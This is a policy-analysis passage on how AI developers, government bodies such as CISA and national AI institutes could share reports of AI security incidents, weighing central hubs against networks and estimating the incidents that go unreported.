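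In their July 2026 agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues propose an AI-focused information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) or similar body that would connect developers, major users of AI and government. It would handle incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, coordinate responses and set rules on access and use. They recommend putting speed ahead of completeness because AI changes so quickly that a vulnerability can become irrelevant within months.

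The agenda drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from government, industry and research. They ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. These rankings reflect the participants' judgment and are not evidence that a new body would work. Gekker and colleagues suggest that, if nobody creates such a body, work could start with smaller projects, including common incident categories and additions to formats such as STIX.

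A reasonable compromise would leave warnings for hospitals, banks and power companies to their existing ISACs and give developers a forum that includes government. The ISACs and the forum could share identifiers and contacts without sharing every report. They could meet through the councils that CISA created in July for government and infrastructure operators, which Edwards (2026) describes in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. CISA had earlier said it wanted its new framework to allow working groups on particular topics. A working group on AI could bring developers and the ISACs together before anyone decides whether to found another center.

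### The White House task force and CISA

In October, President Trump said that his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, would coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

In November the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, described progress on national incident-reporting standards. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump* (2026) notes that no decisions or timetable were reported. The government also didn't say which sectors would have to report attacks, whether reporting would be voluntary, or how any new legal protection would relate to the 2015 law.

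Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a standards body that would also write rules for reporting safety incidents (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). California, New York and the European Union already have their own definitions of a safety incident. If the task force and the companies add two more, a developer might have to describe one event in five ways. The task force and the companies could avoid some of this duplication by agreeing on common fields, such as the date of discovery and the systems affected, even if they set different thresholds for reporting.

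CISA has been missing from public discussion of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought this absence could hinder the task force's work with infrastructure operators. CISA will receive reports under the coming federal rule on cyber incidents and helps to run the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Without CISA, the task force could write a reporting standard that doesn't fit the systems meant to receive the reports. CISA may be contributing privately, but companies can't see that and still need to know whom to contact.

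CISA also had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November than in January 2025, according to figures in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire more than 400 others. Even if all of these roughly 600 people were additional to the November figure, CISA would still be about 400 short of its January 2025 size. New staff will also need time to build relationships with companies whose contacts at CISA have left.

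### Sharing between national AI institutes

Several countries have government institutes that test AI models. The British and American ones know more than most because leading developers are based in their countries or give them access to models. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for them to decide what to share with an international network of such institutes.

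The scheme sorts each kind of information into one of three tiers. The tier depends on whether sharing the information would reveal a company's sensitive information, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security.

| Tier | Default | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share with the whole network | Incident definitions, testing standards, testing software |
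| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, results of tests on released models |
| "High Trust" | Keep out of the network, but perhaps share with a close ally | Test results before a model's release, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers, model weights |

In the invented jailbreak case, an institute could freely share how it defines and rates such an incident. It would have to think harder about sharing its test, because a leaked test might help attackers. If the jailbreak worked on an unreleased model, the result would fall into the top tier.

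This caution has a drawback, since a warning is often most useful before release. An institute that can't share the result could still tell its partners that a type of safeguard had failed and suggest that they test for the same failure. Thurnherr similarly suggests that less detailed reports of cyber incidents might be suitable for sharing.

Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could lead to a research "monoculture." If every institute used the same test, they would all miss any weakness that the test failed to detect. Institutes could share their standards and results while each keeps some tests of its own. Institutes that share results also risk losing developers' trust. A company that expects its test results to be shared abroad may give its own government less access, unless the law requires it to cooperate.

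The American institute has changed a great deal since Thurnherr wrote. It has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing research. Officials have also been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials said. The institute's annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear political interference, while others think being closer to the president could bring it money and influence. For now, other institutes shouldn't rely on it as their only source of information about American models.

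### What public incident databases add

Public incident databases reach journalists, small companies and researchers who don't belong to any private channel. They are usually too slow for urgent warnings and should leave out hazardous details, but they can show which failures recur. Gekker and colleagues propose collections of real incidents that use a consistent format to record who was involved and what happened, so that researchers can compare cases and test response plans against them.

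A database can also help a private channel estimate how much it is missing. Say that a channel has recorded 40 incidents in a year and a public database has recorded 30, with 12 on both lists. The channel therefore knows about 12 of the database's 30 incidents, or 40%. If it also knows about 40% of all other incidents, the total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

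This estimate works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. If companies report many incidents to the channel only after journalists have revealed them, the lists will overlap too much. With 24 shared incidents instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 50, even if the real number of incidents were the same. Common identifiers would help here too, because counting the overlap requires knowing which entries describe the same event.

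### A central hub or a network

A central hub can compare reports from every organization, and it reduces the number of connections they have to maintain. Twelve organizations that all deal directly with one another need 66 sets of contacts and rules, but with a hub they need only 12.

Reports also need fewer handoffs when they go through a hub. If each handoff succeeds 90% of the time, a report that takes two handoffs, from sender to hub and from hub to recipient, has an 81% chance of arriving. A report that needs five handoffs in a network has a 59% chance. Also sending it by a second, independent route of five handoffs raises the chance to about 83%, but someone has to arrange this in advance.

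A hub can fail because of a technical fault, a budget cut or a political decision, and everyone who depends on it then loses contact at once. A network can keep working when one member drops out, as long as the others are in direct contact with one another.

A hub is also an attractive target. If it stores 200 unfixed jailbreaks, one break-in can expose them all, while a break-in at one of ten bodies with 20 each exposes only 20. If attackers are as likely to get into each of the ten bodies as into the hub, splitting up the jailbreaks makes a loss of all 200 much less likely but doesn't change the average number stolen. The hub may also be able to afford better security than ten small bodies, so the network isn't necessarily safer. Gekker and colleagues recommend protecting any sharing system as a high-value asset.

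A small central index would combine some advantages of both designs. It would record each report's identifier, date, general category, severity and current contact, while the details stayed with the bodies that needed them. A body that received a new report could find out who had a similar one and ask them directly. The index would need protection, because an entry showing that a company has an unfixed critical flaw could help an attacker.

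The United States could host an AI index at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Gold Eagle already discloses software flaws through the institute's VINCE platform, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The institute also runs CERT/CC, which receives FLARE-AI's reports. Hosting the index there too would make the three easier to connect, but a failure at the institute would disrupt all of them.

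Each body should therefore also keep a list of direct contacts and practice using it. For the most urgent reports, the sender could use both the central system and a direct call. Recipients would immediately recognize the second copy by the common identifier, so the backup would take little of their time.
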